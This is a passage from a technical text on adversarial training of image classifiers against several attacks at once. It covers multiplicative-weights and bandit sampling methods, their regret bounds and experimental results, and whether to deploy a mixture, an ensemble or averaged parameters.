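The game with networks A, B and C is small enough to run by hand. A has losses of 0.2 and 0.8 against the two attacks, B has 0.7 and 0.3, and C has 0.55 against both. Let η = 0.5, and let the oracle be perfect, meaning it always returns the network with the lowest weighted loss. As before, that is always A or B.

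| Round | Weights | Probabilities | Weighted loss of A | Weighted loss of B | Oracle returns | Cumulative losses after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.500, 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | A (tie) | 0.2, 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.11, 1.49 | 0.426, 0.574 | 0.545 | 0.470 | B | 0.9, 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.57, 1.73 | 0.475, 0.525 | 0.515 | 0.490 | B | 1.6, 1.4 |
| 4 | 2.23, 2.01 | 0.525, 0.475 | 0.485 | 0.510 | A | 1.8, 2.2 |
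| 5 | 2.46, 3.00 | 0.450, 0.550 | 0.530 | 0.480 | B | 2.5, 2.5 |

In each pair of numbers, the first belongs to attack 1 and the second to attack 2. After round 1, attack 2 has the larger total, so its probability rises and the oracle switches to B. One round of B does not close the gap, so the oracle returns B again. The second round of B gives attack 1 the larger total, and the oracle goes back to A.

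After five rounds, both attacks have a total loss of 2.5, an average of 0.5 per round. The output draws A with probability 2/5 and B with probability 3/5, which is the equilibrium mixture. Keeping only the network from round 5 would give B, which has a worst-attack loss of 0.70.

The attacker's weighted losses add up to 2.425, and playing either attack in every round would have given a total of 2.5. The average regret is therefore (2.5 − 2.425)/5, or about 0.015. The proof's bound on the average regret is much larger, ln 2 / (0.5 × 5) + 0.5/8 = 0.34, so it guarantees only that the mixture's worst expected loss is at most 0.5 + 0.34 = 0.84.

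The run does not stay exactly at equilibrium. At the start of round 6 both weights are 3.49, so the probabilities are even again, and the same five rounds repeat if the oracle keeps breaking ties in favour of A. Stopping after six rounds would leave attack 2 with an average payoff of 0.55. But after T rounds, the larger of the two attacks' total payoffs never exceeds 0.5T by more than 0.3, so the mixture is within 0.3/T of the value of the game. The general bound shrinks only as 1/√T because it must also hold for much less regular payoffs.

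### How many rounds the guarantee requires

With six attacks and 40 rounds, as in Awasthi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, sqrt(2 ln K / T) is about 0.30. If the payoff is the error rate and τ is 0.4, the theorem guarantees only that the worst expected error is at most 70%, even with a perfect oracle. The best step size would reduce the regret error to 0.15 and the bound to 55%. Under either bound, the mixture could still be much worse than the best single network.

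Solving for T gives the number of rounds for a chosen regret error ε: 2 ln K / ε² from the theorem as stated, or ln K / (2ε²) with the best step size. For ε = 0.05:

| Attacks | Rounds, theorem as stated | Rounds, best step size | Attack losses to measure, theorem as stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,434 | 359 | 8,604 |
| 21 | 2,436 | 609 | 51,156 |
| 1,000,000 | 11,053 | 2,764 | about 11 billion |

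The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of attacks, so going from six attacks to a million multiplies the number of rounds by less than eight. This makes multiplicative weights attractive for long lists. But step 4 still measures every attack loss in every round, and each measurement means running an attack search on a sample of images, so the total work grows slightly faster than the length of the list. Each round also calls the training oracle, which in the theorem means a complete training run. Most designers cannot do even 359 such runs, so practical versions keep training a single network from one round to the next.

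Halving ε takes four times as many rounds, and no cleverer rule for updating the weights can improve on that in general. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* notes that a tighter analysis of multiplicative weights matches a lower bound on regret. That bound is for the hardest sequences of payoffs, and particular games can be easier, as in the five-round run.

Small losses can also reduce the number of rounds needed. Chen and colleagues prove a second bound, α(1 + η)τ + ln K / (ηT), in which part of the error is proportional to τ. With a perfect oracle and the best choice of η, it gives a regret error of ε after 4τ ln K / ε² rounds, provided ε is at most 2τ, which keeps η at 1 or below. For six attacks, τ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, this is 144 rounds. The bound improves on ln K / (2ε²) only when τ is below 1/8, or 12.5%, but Tramèr and Boneh's multi-attack CIFAR-10 networks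 had worst-attack errors of 30% to 39%.

Regret can fall faster when one option is consistently the best. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) studies multiplicative weights, also known as Hedge, when the payoffs are independent random draws and the best option leads the others by at least Δ on average. Total expected regret then stays below (4 ln K + 25)/Δ, however long the run. For six attacks and a lead of 0.1, this limit is about 322, which guarantees an average regret of 0.05 only after about 6,400 rounds, later than the general bound does. Adversarial training also tends to remove such leads. An attack that stays ahead gains weight until the oracle returns networks that handle it better, and at equilibrium several attacks are usually tied.

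### The test on corrupted digits

Chen and colleagues tried the algorithm on MNIST with four sets of corruptions. Each set contains the original images and three altered versions:

- **Background:** a light grey tint, a gradient or a checkerboard behind the digit.
- **Shrink:** a 25% reduction in width, in height or in both.
- **Pixel:** independent random noise on every pixel, from −0.15 to −0.05, from −0.05 to 0.05 or from 0.05 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1.
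- **Mixed:** the checkerboard, the shrinkage in both directions and the darkest of the three kinds of noise.

The networks have one hidden layer of 1,024 units. Each oracle call is 500 gradient steps on batches of 100 images, slightly less than one pass through the 55,000 training images. Chen and colleagues implemented the oracle in two ways. The hybrid method gives each training image one corruption, drawn according to the current probabilities. The composite method trains on all four versions of every image in the batch and weights their losses by the probabilities. The two methods have the same expected loss, but the composite method has no noise from randomly choosing corruptions and processes four times as many images per step.

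They compared both methods with three baselines over T = 50 rounds. The first baseline trains every network on the same single corruption. The second, the even split, trains each network on one corruption and rotates through the four from round to round. The third is the hybrid method with each probability fixed at one quarter. The table lists the average cross-entropy of the 50 networks under the corruption that is worst for the mixture, averaged over ten runs. The last row gives the loss of an ensemble that averages the output probabilities of the 50 composite networks.

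| Method | Background | Shrink | Pixel | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single corruption, best of the four | 8.85 | 7.19 | 1.82 | 8.75 |
| Even split | 28.35 | 11.54 | 1.93 | 9.92 |
| Equal probabilities | 2.06 | 1.74 | 1.30 | 1.46 |
| Multiplicative weights, hybrid | 1.38 | 1.48 | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| Multiplicative weights, composite | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Composite networks as an ensemble | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

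The even split shows that it is not enough to train some networks in the mixture on each corruption. Three quarters of the networks were never trained on the corruption that turns out to be worst, and some of them are confidently wrong on it. Training each network on a mix of corruptions removes most of the loss, even with equal probabilities.

The hybrid method differs from equal probabilities only in its weight updates, so comparing the two shows what the updates add. They reduce the loss by 33% on the background set, 15% on the shrink set and 7% on the mixed set. On the pixel set the reduction is about 1%, and the confidence intervals touch. The composite method does better than the hybrid method, but Chen and colleagues did not test it with equal probabilities, so its advantage could come from the extra images per step.

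The individual networks are not very good. Their cross-entropy of 1.25 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.29 for the correct digit, compared with 0.83 for the ensemble's loss of 0.19. The gap between the last two rows is much larger than the gap between multiplicative weights and equal probabilities, so how the designer combines the networks matters at least as much here as how the algorithm weights the corruptions.

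Chen and colleagues also tried increasing the step size from sqrt(ln K / (2T)), which is 0.12 for four corruptions and 50 rounds, to about 4.8 times that value, and the worst-case loss fell. With both step sizes, the probabilities moved away from one quarter each and settled at a distribution that was the same from run to run, but they settled sooner with the larger step. Hoeffding's lemma also supports a larger step, since for losses between 0 and 1 it gives a best step size of four times the original. They tested only these two settings, so the experiment does not show how large the step can be before results get worse.

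The theorem does not strictly cover these runs, because the cross-entropies exceed 1 and Chen and colleagues assume without proof that 500 gradient steps come within a factor α of the best network. They did observe that the weighting rule helps on a small problem.

The corruptions in this test also do not adapt to the network. A checkerboard background is the same for every θ, so running the network on a set of altered images and averaging the losses gives an accurate measurement of a corruption's loss. An attack, by contrast, has to search for the most damaging image again for each new θ_t. If the search does not find that image, the measured L_i(θ_t) is too low, and the attack receives less weight than it would under its true loss.

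## Cutting the cost by training on one attack at a time

Practical versions of multiplicative weights train one network throughout. They also pick a single attack at random for each batch of images, instead of running all K attacks on every training image.

As in Chen and colleagues' hybrid method, choosing an attack at random adds noise but leaves the training objective unchanged on average. If we choose attack i with probability q_i, the expected gradient is Σ_i q_i ∇L_i(θ), the same as if we ran all K attacks and weighted each loss by q_i.

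### One training run in place of T

Awasthi and colleagues turned their multiplicative weights algorithm into a single run in this way:

1. Give every attack the weight w_i = 1, and set aside part of the training data for validation.
2. For each batch, draw an attack with probability proportional to its weight, run its search on the batch, and take a gradient step on the altered images.
3. After r epochs, run all K attacks on the validation images and multiply each weight w_i by exp(η L_i).
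4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been T rounds.
5. Return the average of the last h parameter vectors, one from the end of each round.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used 40 rounds of five epochs and held back 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for validation. Each round therefore runs 225,000 attack searches for training and, with six attacks, 30,000 for validation. Measuring every attack on the held-out images adds only about 13% to the number of searches, whereas running all six on every training image would multiply the training searches by six. With 21 attacks, validation would rise to 105,000 searches per round, nearly half as many as training.

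The attacker's regret bound still holds after these changes, but the comparison with τ is no longer guaranteed, because five more epochs of training may not bring the network close to the best one for the current weights. The algorithm also returns a single network, although the theorem requires a mixture. Awasthi and colleagues justify this by assuming that the losses are close to convex. The case for the method therefore depends on its experimental results.

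### Six attacks on a ResNet-50

The experiments use a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network, and six attacks: l-infinity, l2 and l1 changes to the pixels, and the same three types of change to the DCT coefficients. Awasthi and colleagues compared multiplicative weights with two simpler rules. Round robin goes through the attacks in a fixed order, one per batch. Greedy trains only on the attack with the highest validation loss in each round. The table gives accuracies in percent.

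| Method | CIFAR-10: worst attack | CIFAR-10: union | CIFAR-10: unaltered | MNIST: worst attack | MNIST: union | MNIST: unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 34.6 ± 5.6 | 32.0 ± 4.6 | 78.6 ± 1.5 | 22.1 ± 17.2 | 12.3 ± 9.8 | 77.2 ± 37.6 |
| Round robin | 30.0 ± 1.5 | 29.7 ± 1.4 | 81.8 ± 0.4 | 9.8 ± 8.7 | 3.7 ± 5.0 | 60.9 ± 32.3 |
| Multiplicative weights, h = 1 | 35.7 ± 6.4 | 33.2 ± 6.0 | 79.6 ± 0.5 | 57.6 ± 7.8 | 35.3 ± 4.5 | 91.0 ± 10.5 |
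| Multiplicative weights, h = 3 | 39.1 ± 1.7 | 36.2 ± 1.9 | 80.7 ± 0.9 | 57.6 ± 8.5 | 35.9 ± 6.7 | 91.4 ± 9.6 |

The extra training time is modest. On CIFAR-10, multiplicative weights took 9.5 hours, compared with 7.7 hours for ordinary adversarial training on the pixel l-infinity attack alone. Greedy took 8.7 hours. Round robin took the longest, 10.6 hours, even though it measures nothing on validation images. This is probably because a third of its batches use the two l1 attacks, which take 20 search steps instead of ten. On MNIST, multiplicative weights took 2.9 hours and training on the single attack took 2.3.

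On CIFAR-10, the fair comparison is with multiplicative weights at h = 1, because greedy and round robin return their last network without averaging. Multiplicative weights then leads greedy by 1.1 points, with a spread of about six points on each side, so the lead is not evidence of a difference. It leads round robin by 5.7 points, still less than the spread of the multiplicative weights runs. Averaging three parameter vectors (h = 3) adds another 3.4 points and makes the runs much more consistent. The lead over round robin is then nine points, far more than the spread between runs, but greedy and round robin might have gained as much from averaging.

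It is also unclear whether the h = 3 row describes an ensemble or a single network with averaged parameters. The algorithm returns averaged parameters. But when Awasthi and colleagues later compare parameter averaging with an ensemble of the same three networks, they list the CIFAR-10 figure from the main results, 39.13%, under the ensemble and give 40.52% for averaged parameters. The MNIST figures have the same mismatch, with 57.57% for the ensemble and 57.23% for averaged parameters. Either the main results come from an ensemble or the labels in the later comparison are swapped. The ranking of the methods is the same in both cases, but an ensemble of three networks takes three times as much compute to run as one network.

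Multiplicative weights improved the worst case on CIFAR-10 by giving up accuracy against some other attacks, as expected of a method that targets the worst attack. With h = 3, it gained 9.1 points over round robin on the pixel l-infinity attack, which round robin handled worst, but lost 6.6 on pixel l1 and 3.4 on DCT l-infinity. Average accuracy over all six attacks was almost the same, at 52.4% for round robin and 52.3% for multiplicative weights.

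The attack limits made this easier. Awasthi and colleagues used an l-infinity limit of 0.06, nearly twice the usual 8/255, and an l2 limit of 0.1, a fifth of the usual 0.5. Every method kept about 70% accuracy against both l2 attacks, so round robin used a third of its training on attacks that required little training to resist. Adaptive weights would probably gain less if the attacks were similarly difficult.

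The very large lead on MNIST seems to come from unstable round-robin training more than from a bad allocation of effort. Round-robin accuracy on unaltered digits was 61%, with a spread of 32, so some runs barely learned to read digits. The MNIST results also bear on the concern that training for the worst attack could leave union accuracy far behind. With multiplicative weights, union accuracy is about 22 points below accuracy against the worst single attack, compared with at most nine points in the average-trained and union-trained networks of Tramèr and Boneh and of Maini and colleagues. The lists of attacks differ, so the training objective may not be the only cause. On CIFAR-10 the gap with multiplicative weights is three points.

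### Full feedback and bandit feedback

In step 3 the attacker gets full feedback, meaning that it learns the payoff of every attack, including those it has hardly used. Under bandit feedback, a player learns only the payoff of the option it chose, like a gambler who sees only what his own slot machine ("one-armed bandit") pays. Training already provides bandit feedback, because the search that alters a batch also produces the network's loss on that batch. An attacker that relies on this feedback needs no validation searches.

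The recorded losses for the other attacks become outdated because the network keeps changing after they are measured. An attack with probability 0.01 comes up once in 100 batches on average. If its last recorded loss was low, a rule that favours high losses will keep its probability low, and the network can lose its robustness to that attack long before its loss is measured again. This can happen within a single epoch, as in Jiang and Singh's l1 fine-tuning experiment.

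Multiplicative weights has a standard correction for missing payoffs. In each round, the attacker picks attack i with probability q_i, records L_i/q_i for it, and records zero for all the others. The average record for attack i is then q_i · L_i/q_i = L_i, its true loss. However, the records for rare attacks are very noisy. At q_i = 0.01, a loss of 0.5 appears as 50 about once in 100 rounds and as zero otherwise. This noise raises the number of rounds in the usual regret bound from order ln K / ε² to order K ln K / ε². Each round measures one attack instead of K, so the total number of measurements is about the same. The sampling methods below use fixed probabilities or rely on recent records, without this correction.

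### Fixed sampling and sampling by error

The simplest rule is to choose each batch's attack uniformly at random, without using feedback. *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2020) proposed this as stochastic adversarial training (SAT). Its expected gradient equals the gradient of the average loss, so SAT should produce much the same network as AVG with about 1/K of the attack computation.

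*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models* (Croce and Hein, 2021) introduces E-AT, which makes two changes to this scheme. The first is to drop the l2 attack. If a linear classifier gives two points the same label, it also gives that label to every point between them. A linear classifier that resists the l1 and l-infinity attacks therefore also resists every change that lies between a permitted l1 change and a permitted l-infinity change. At the usual CIFAR-10 limits, this covers every l2 change of size up to about 0.6, which is above the usual l2 limit of 0.5. The two permitted sets by themselves contain every l2 change only up to 0.22. Deep networks are not linear, but when Croce and Hein varied the l1 and l-infinity limits while keeping the predicted l2 radius fixed, the l2 robustness of the trained networks stayed similar. The argument also explains why E-AT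 did so badly when Jiang and Singh raised the l2 limit to 1.5.

The second change is to sample each of the two remaining attacks in proportion to its current error rate:

probability of attack i = err_i / (err_1 + err_∞)

Each err_i is a running average over the batches that used attack i, and it resets every epoch. This is bandit feedback, but with only two attacks, neither average gets very out of date. Croce and Hein use the rule for short fine-tuning of a network that is already robust to one attack. For training from scratch, they found that alternating the attacks or choosing them with equal probability works well enough.

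The table gives union accuracies on CIFAR-10 in percent. Madaan and colleagues used a larger network and a smaller l1 limit than Croce and Hein did, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Madaan and colleagues, from scratch | Croce and Hein, three epochs of fine-tuning | Croce and Hein, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVG | 34.1 ± 0.1 (16.9 hours) | 40.6 ± 0.4 (479 seconds per epoch) | 40.1 |
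| MAX | 39.7 ± 0.5 (16.3 hours) | 42.2 ± 0.6 (466 seconds) | 44.0 |
| MSD | 42.7 ± 0.5 (16.7 hours) | 42.6 ± 0.2 (306 seconds) | 43.9 |
| SAT | 35.0 ± 0.5 (5.5 hours) | 41.0 ± 0.3 (161 seconds) | 40.4 |
| E-AT | – | 42.2 ± 0.8 (160 seconds) | 42.4 |

SAT matches or slightly beats AVG in every column in a third of the training time, as follows from the argument about expected gradients. It also shares AVG's weakness, trailing MAX by 1.2 to 4.7 points. E-AT closes all of the gap with MAX in fine-tuning and about half of it in training from scratch. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, training an l-infinity-trained ResNet-50 for one more epoch gave a union accuracy of 21.7% with E-AT and 19.4% with SAT.

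Madaan and colleagues started with SAT and added a penalty when the model's predictions differ between the original, attacked and noisy versions of an image. The penalty raised union accuracy from 35.0% to 40.6% and added 1.3 hours of training, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 86.6% to 80.3%. Adding a second network that learns what noise to use raised union accuracy to 41.4%, and training took 8.4 hours in total. On this evidence, changing the training loss can recover more of the shortfall than better ways of choosing attacks have so far.

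Fine-tuning makes multi-attack robustness practical for very large networks. Croce and Hein started with a 70-layer network that had 65.6% accuracy under l-infinity attack but only 8.1% under l1. Three epochs of fine-tuning with E-AT raised its union accuracy from 8.1% to 51.2% but lowered its l-infinity accuracy by 11.3 points.

E-AT's sampling rule responds to differences in error, but it has no regret guarantee. If the error rates of two attacks stay at 0.6 and 0.4, E-AT uses the first attack in 60% of batches, and the attacker gains an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 per round. Always using the first attack would gain 0.6, so the average regret stays at 0.08 however long training lasts. Multiplicative weights accumulates the difference between the error rates, so with η = 0.5 the first attack's share passes 99% after 46 rounds. E-AT is a compromise between the average and the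 worst attack, and longer training does not move it closer to the worst case.

### Separate weights for every image

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, also adapt their weights to the losses, but for the union loss. (They are a different group from the Wang and colleagues of the 21-attack experiments.) Their training method, AMPGD, gives each image its own distribution w over attacks and alternates between improving the altered images and updating w:

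w ← Π( w + β (L − γ (w − 1/K)) )

L is the list of the image's K losses, and β is a step size. Π moves the result to the nearest probability distribution by subtracting one constant from every entry and replacing negative entries with zero. The term with γ pulls the weights towards an even split. At γ = 0, the best response puts all the weight on the worst attack, as in MAX, and as γ grows, the method approaches AVG. For losses of 0.2 and 0.8, the weights settle at 0.2 and 0.8 when γ = 1, and at 0.47 and 0.53 when γ = 10.

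Unlike multiplicative weights, this update adds to the weights instead of multiplying them, so it can set a weight to exactly zero. If the weights were sampling probabilities, an attack with zero weight would never be sampled again, and its record would never change. AMPGD avoids this problem by running every attack on every image, but that means it saves no computation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues put its computation at 1.15 times that of AVG or MAX.

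Under AutoAttack, AMPGD reached a union accuracy of 46.2% on CIFAR-10 and 59.3% on MNIST, compared with 44.1% and 55.9% for MSD. The paper doesn't report how much these figures vary between runs. It also lists 30.8% for MAX on CIFAR-10, but Croce and Hein got 44.0% from MAX at almost the same limits, so only AMPGD's lead over MSD means much.

### Rewarding progress: Calibrated Adversarial Sampling

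E-AT needs two attacks, and AMPGD's computation grows with the number of attacks. Wang and colleagues designed Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS; 2025, revised 2026) for long lists of attacks. It fine-tunes a network on one attack per batch and treats the choice of attack as a bandit problem, in which the reward is the improvement in robustness from training on the chosen attack. The loss on each batch weights altered images eight times as heavily as unaltered ones.

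The reward for attack i has two parts. The first measures how quickly the network is learning to resist that attack:

own reward = −u_i · (slope of log L_i over the most recent batches that used attack i)

Here u_i is an importance weight that the designer sets in advance. The second part measures what training on attack i seems to do for the others:

cross reward = Σ over k ≠ i of u_k · (n_ik / n_k) · log(previous L_k / latest L_k)

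For each other attack k, CAS compares the losses on the last two batches that used k. It attributes a share n_ik/n_k of the change to each attack i used in between, where n_k is the number of batches in the interval and n_ik is the number that used attack i. Suppose the loss under fog rises by 10% over an interval with three l-infinity batches and one blur batch. CAS then attributes three quarters of the rise to the l-infinity attack, even if the blur batch caused all of it. Such errors may average out over enough intervals, but any single estimate is rough, especially since the two losses also come from different images.

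CAS adds the two parts to get R_i and computes a score,

s_i = exp(α R_i) + sqrt(2 ln N / N_i)

where N is the number of batches so far and N_i is the number that used attack i. It then draws the next attack with probability proportional to u_i s_i. The square root is an exploration term, which raises the score of attacks that have rarely come up. With 21 equally used attacks, it is about 1.03 after 210 batches, as large as the exponential term for an attack with zero reward, and 0.39 after 2,100.

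The exploration term comes from the upper confidence bound (UCB) method for bandits, which always picks the option with the highest sum of average reward and exploration term. When each option's rewards come from a fixed distribution between 0 and 1, UCB picks an option whose average reward is Δ below the best only about 8 ln T / Δ² times in T rounds. That result does not carry over to CAS, because the rewards change as the network trains, the exponential has no upper limit, and CAS draws attacks at random in proportion to their scores.

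#### What the reward pursues

The reward depends on changes in the logarithm of the loss, not on the level of the loss. Suppose the network's loss under attack 1 is stuck at 2.0, while its loss under attack 2 falls from 1.0 to 0.5 over 50 batches. With importance weights of 1, no cross rewards and α = 10, the exponential term is 1 for attack 1 and about 1.15 for attack 2, so CAS favours attack 2. Multiplicative weights would shift steadily towards attack 1. CAS therefore spends less time on an attack that the network cannot learn to resist, even if that attack is the worst case. This may be sensible when the aim is a good average across attacks.

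CAS also adapts less as training levels off. Once the losses stop changing, every reward is close to zero. As the exploration term shrinks too, the sampling probabilities return to the designer's importance weights, and CAS then samples attacks at random with fixed probabilities.

#### Results on 21 attacks

The 21 attacks are the three l_p attacks, a perceptual attack that uses a learned measure of visual similarity, and 17 visual effects such as snow, wood grain and kaleidoscope patterns. Wang and colleagues gave each l_p attack an importance weight of 6 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, and each other attack a weight of 1. On SVHN, a dataset of house number photographs, they gave the weight of 6 to snow, fog and blur. They fine-tuned an 18-layer network for ten epochs, five times per method. The comparison includes PCGrad, which computes a gradient for every attack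 and removes the parts that conflict. The table shows the weighted average accuracy over all 21 attacks, in percent, and the mean training time across the three datasets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 51.41 ± 0.40 | 27.53 ± 0.46 | 55.91 ± 0.73 | 2,387 |
| E-AT | 51.50 ± 0.33 | 27.62 ± 0.48 | 56.32 ± 0.71 | 2,391 |
| CAS | 51.79 ± 0.35 | 27.99 ± 0.37 | 57.76 ± 0.67 | 2,408 |
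| AVG | 51.46 ± 0.23 | 27.43 ± 0.32 | 56.33 ± 0.41 | 47,241 |
| PCGrad | 52.07 ± 0.15 | 28.14 ± 0.16 | 57.58 ± 0.36 | 47,824 |

Sampling is almost 20 times faster and reduces accuracy very little. SAT is within half a point of AVG on all three datasets, and CAS is within 0.3 points of PCGrad. The choice of sampling rule matters less. CAS leads SAT by less than half a point on the two CIFAR datasets, which is about the size of the spread between runs. On SVHN it leads by 1.9 points, roughly four standard errors, so the adaptive rule probably does help there.

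The whole gain seems to come from the cross reward. Without it, CAS scores 51.42% on CIFAR-10, 27.54% on CIFAR-100 and 55.77% on SVHN, practically the same as SAT. Removing the exploration term lowers the score by about 0.2 points on each dataset. On CIFAR-10, varying α between 1 and 20 hardly changes the score, but setting it to 50 lowers the score by about a point.

The designer's importance weights make a bigger difference than the bandit rule does. On CIFAR-10, raising the weight of each l_p attack from 1 to 12 increased average l_p accuracy from 50.4% to 53.2% and reduced average accuracy against the other attacks from 53.0% to 49.2%. With the default weight of 6, CAS had lower l_p accuracy than SAT (52.9% against 53.8%) but higher accuracy on the other 18 attacks (50.7% against 49.0%). Wang and colleagues report only averages, not worst-attack or union accuracies, so it is unclear whether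 CAS leaves some attack almost undefended.

The convergence proof gives little support to the adaptive rule. It shows that the expected squared distance to a minimiser θ* falls at a rate of 1/t if the learning rate also falls as 1/t, whereas the experiments keep the learning rate at 0.1. The proof's strong-convexity assumption, which deep networks do not satisfy, requires that for every set of sampling probabilities used during training

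⟨∇L_t(θ), θ − θ*⟩ ≥ μ ‖θ − θ*‖² for all θ

where L_t is the attack loss weighted by the probabilities at step t, and μ is a positive constant. Now let θ approach θ* from any direction. The right side shrinks faster than the distance, so the slope of L_t at θ* cannot be negative in any direction, and for a smooth loss this means that the gradient there is zero. The same θ* must therefore minimise every weighted loss that arises in training. If the probabilities vary enough, θ* minimises each attack loss separately, and then the attacks do not conflict at all. The proof thus excludes the trade-offs between attacks that CAS is meant to manage.

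### Choosing a sampling rule

When the goal is a good average over attacks of known importance, the natural default is to sample attacks at random, with fixed probabilities equal to their importance. This needs no records or tuning. CAS takes almost the same compute and is worth trying on a long list of attacks where training on some undoes the training on others, since its cross reward is the part that helped.

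The best choice of method for union accuracy against l_p attacks depends on the compute budget. E-AT suits a designer who can run only one search per image, provided that the l2 limit lies within the radius its geometry covers. When training from scratch, MSD and MAX each add roughly 1.5 points over E-AT, but MSD needs about twice as much computation and MAX about three times as much. In a short fine-tuning run, the extra computation adds almost nothing.

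Multiplicative weights is suited to cases where the worst single attack matters, because it keeps raising an attack's weight for as long as that attack remains stronger than the others. Neither Awasthi and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues compared it with SAT, E-AT or CAS, so its advantage over them is unmeasured. The closest available evidence is the comparison with round-robin. The validation searches can take much less computation than in the ResNet-50 experiments. Measuring an error rate on 500 images gives a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points and, with 21 attacks, takes 10,500 searches per update. That is less than 5% of the searches required for five epochs of CIFAR-10 training.

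If even that takes too much compute, the designer can use the losses from the training batches and set a minimum probability of choosing each attack. With batches of 128 images and a minimum of 1%, the designer would measure even the least-used attack about four times per epoch on CIFAR-10.

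## Choosing the network to deploy: a mixture, an ensemble or a single model

Multiplicative weights produces T networks, and the theorem bounds the loss of their uniform mixture. A designer may want to deploy something else, because the mixture picks a network at random to make each prediction and requires storing all T. The alternatives are an ensemble that averages the networks' predictions, a network with averaged parameters, and a single network chosen from the T.

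The choice matters even in the small game with networks A, B and C:

| Deployed | Worst-attack loss |
|---|---|
| Mixture of A and B, with the draw hidden | 0.50 |
| C, the best single network | 0.55 |
| B, the last network of the five-round run | 0.70 |
| Mixture of A and B, with the draw known | 0.74 |

In the last row, the attacker picks an attack after seeing which network was drawn. It uses attack 2 against A and attack 1 against B, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.74. If the attacker can see the draw, the mixture is therefore worse than C and slightly worse than always using B.

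The run cannot supply C either, because a perfect oracle only ever returns A or B.

A mixture can use fewer than T networks. After the run, the designer has a table of every L_i(θ_t) and can solve a linear program for the probabilities p_t that minimise the largest of the K sums Σ_t p_t L_i(θ_t). Some optimal solution uses at most K networks, so six are enough for six attacks. On the measured losses, the largest sum for this solution is no higher than for the uniform mixture.

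### What the attacker may know

The loss stays at or below 0.50 even if the attacker knows both networks and their probabilities, 0.4 and 0.6. Only the result of the draw has to stay hidden, and only until the attacker has chosen an attack. The theorem allows the attacker to see the drawn network after that, before altering the image. An attacker who must alter the image before the draw has to use the same altered image against both networks, which can only lower the loss.

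The designer also has to draw again for every use. A designer who draws once and keeps the result has deployed a single network, A or B, and an attacker with time to probe the system can find out which. But fresh draws help an attacker who can retry. If an altered image fools A but not B, each submission succeeds with probability 0.4, and at least one of five succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The guarantee limits the average loss per use, so it helps little when the attacker needs only one success.

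An attacker can benefit from knowing only whether the deployed network has a defence. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) ran nine attacks on 181 image classifiers. The attacker had no access to the target and prepared each altered image on a substitute network. Attacks did more damage when the substitute and target were both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, undefended substitutes reduced the accuracy of undefended targets by about 49 points more than the best defended substitute did. Against defended targets, defended substitutes had an advantage of at least 4.6 points on average. Knowing whether the target is defended is therefore much less useful against the defended networks that adversarial training produces.

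### Averaging predictions

An ensemble has no draw to hide. Let f̄(x′) = (1/T) Σ_t f_θt(x′) be the average of the networks' output probabilities. If the loss is convex in the prediction, Jensen's inequality gives, for every altered input x′,

ℓ(f̄(x′), y) ≤ (1/T) Σ_t ℓ(f_θt(x′), y)

An attacker facing the ensemble looks for the x′ that makes the left side largest. The maximum of an average cannot exceed the average of the separate maxima, so

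max over x′ of ℓ(f̄(x′), y) ≤ (1/T) Σ_t max over x′ of ℓ(f_θt(x′), y)

with x′ restricted to attack i's permitted set S_i(x) on both sides. Averaging over the data turns the left side into the ensemble's loss under attack i and the right side into (1/T) Σ_t L_i(θ_t), the quantity that the mixture's guarantee bounds. This is true for every attack, so the ensemble inherits the whole bound. Chen and colleagues prove the result for any losses that are convex in the prediction.

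Cross-entropy meets this condition because −log p is convex in p. If one network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their average cross-entropy is 1.20. The ensemble gives it 0.5, for a cross-entropy of 0.69. Chen and colleagues' digit experiment showed the same effect on a larger scale, and the ensemble's losses were at most about a quarter of the mixture's.

The regret bound, however, needs a loss with a maximum, and capping cross-entropy destroys its convexity. Blending a little of the uniform distribution into each prediction limits the loss while keeping it convex in the original prediction. With ten classes and 1% blended in, the correct label always has a probability of at least 0.001, so the loss stays below 6.91.

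The error rate is not convex in the prediction, so an ensemble can have a higher error rate than the mixture. Suppose three networks vote, and an attack fools two of them on 60% of images and none on the rest. A network drawn at random errs on 40% of images, while the vote errs on 60%. The vote's error rate is at most twice the mixture's, because a majority vote can fail only where at least half of the networks fail. If the attack instead fools exactly one network on every image, a network drawn at random errs on a third of images and the vote errs on none. An ensemble therefore helps most when an altered image that fools one network rarely fools the others.

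The main drawback of an ensemble is computation, since it runs all its networks on every input and a mixture runs only one. Sometimes a vote over a modest number of random draws is enough. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) considers classifiers that add random noise to the input. It fixes t noise samples in advance and takes the majority vote of the resulting predictions. If t is of order log |𝒜|, where 𝒜 is the set of options open to the attacker, then with high probability the vote's adversarial loss is closely related to that of the random classifier. The vote always gives the same input the same label, which the paper describes as desirable for critical decisions.

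### Averaging parameters

Averaging the networks' parameters would give one network that costs no more to run than any other, but the proof does not carry over. Jensen's inequality would require the loss to be convex in θ, and two hidden units are enough to break that. Let

f(x) = max(0, w_1 x) + max(0, w_2 x)

This function is |x| both when w = (1, −1) and when w = (−1, 1), because the change only swaps the two units. Averaging the two parameter vectors gives (0, 0), and that network outputs zero for every input. Averaging the two networks' predictions instead gives |x|.

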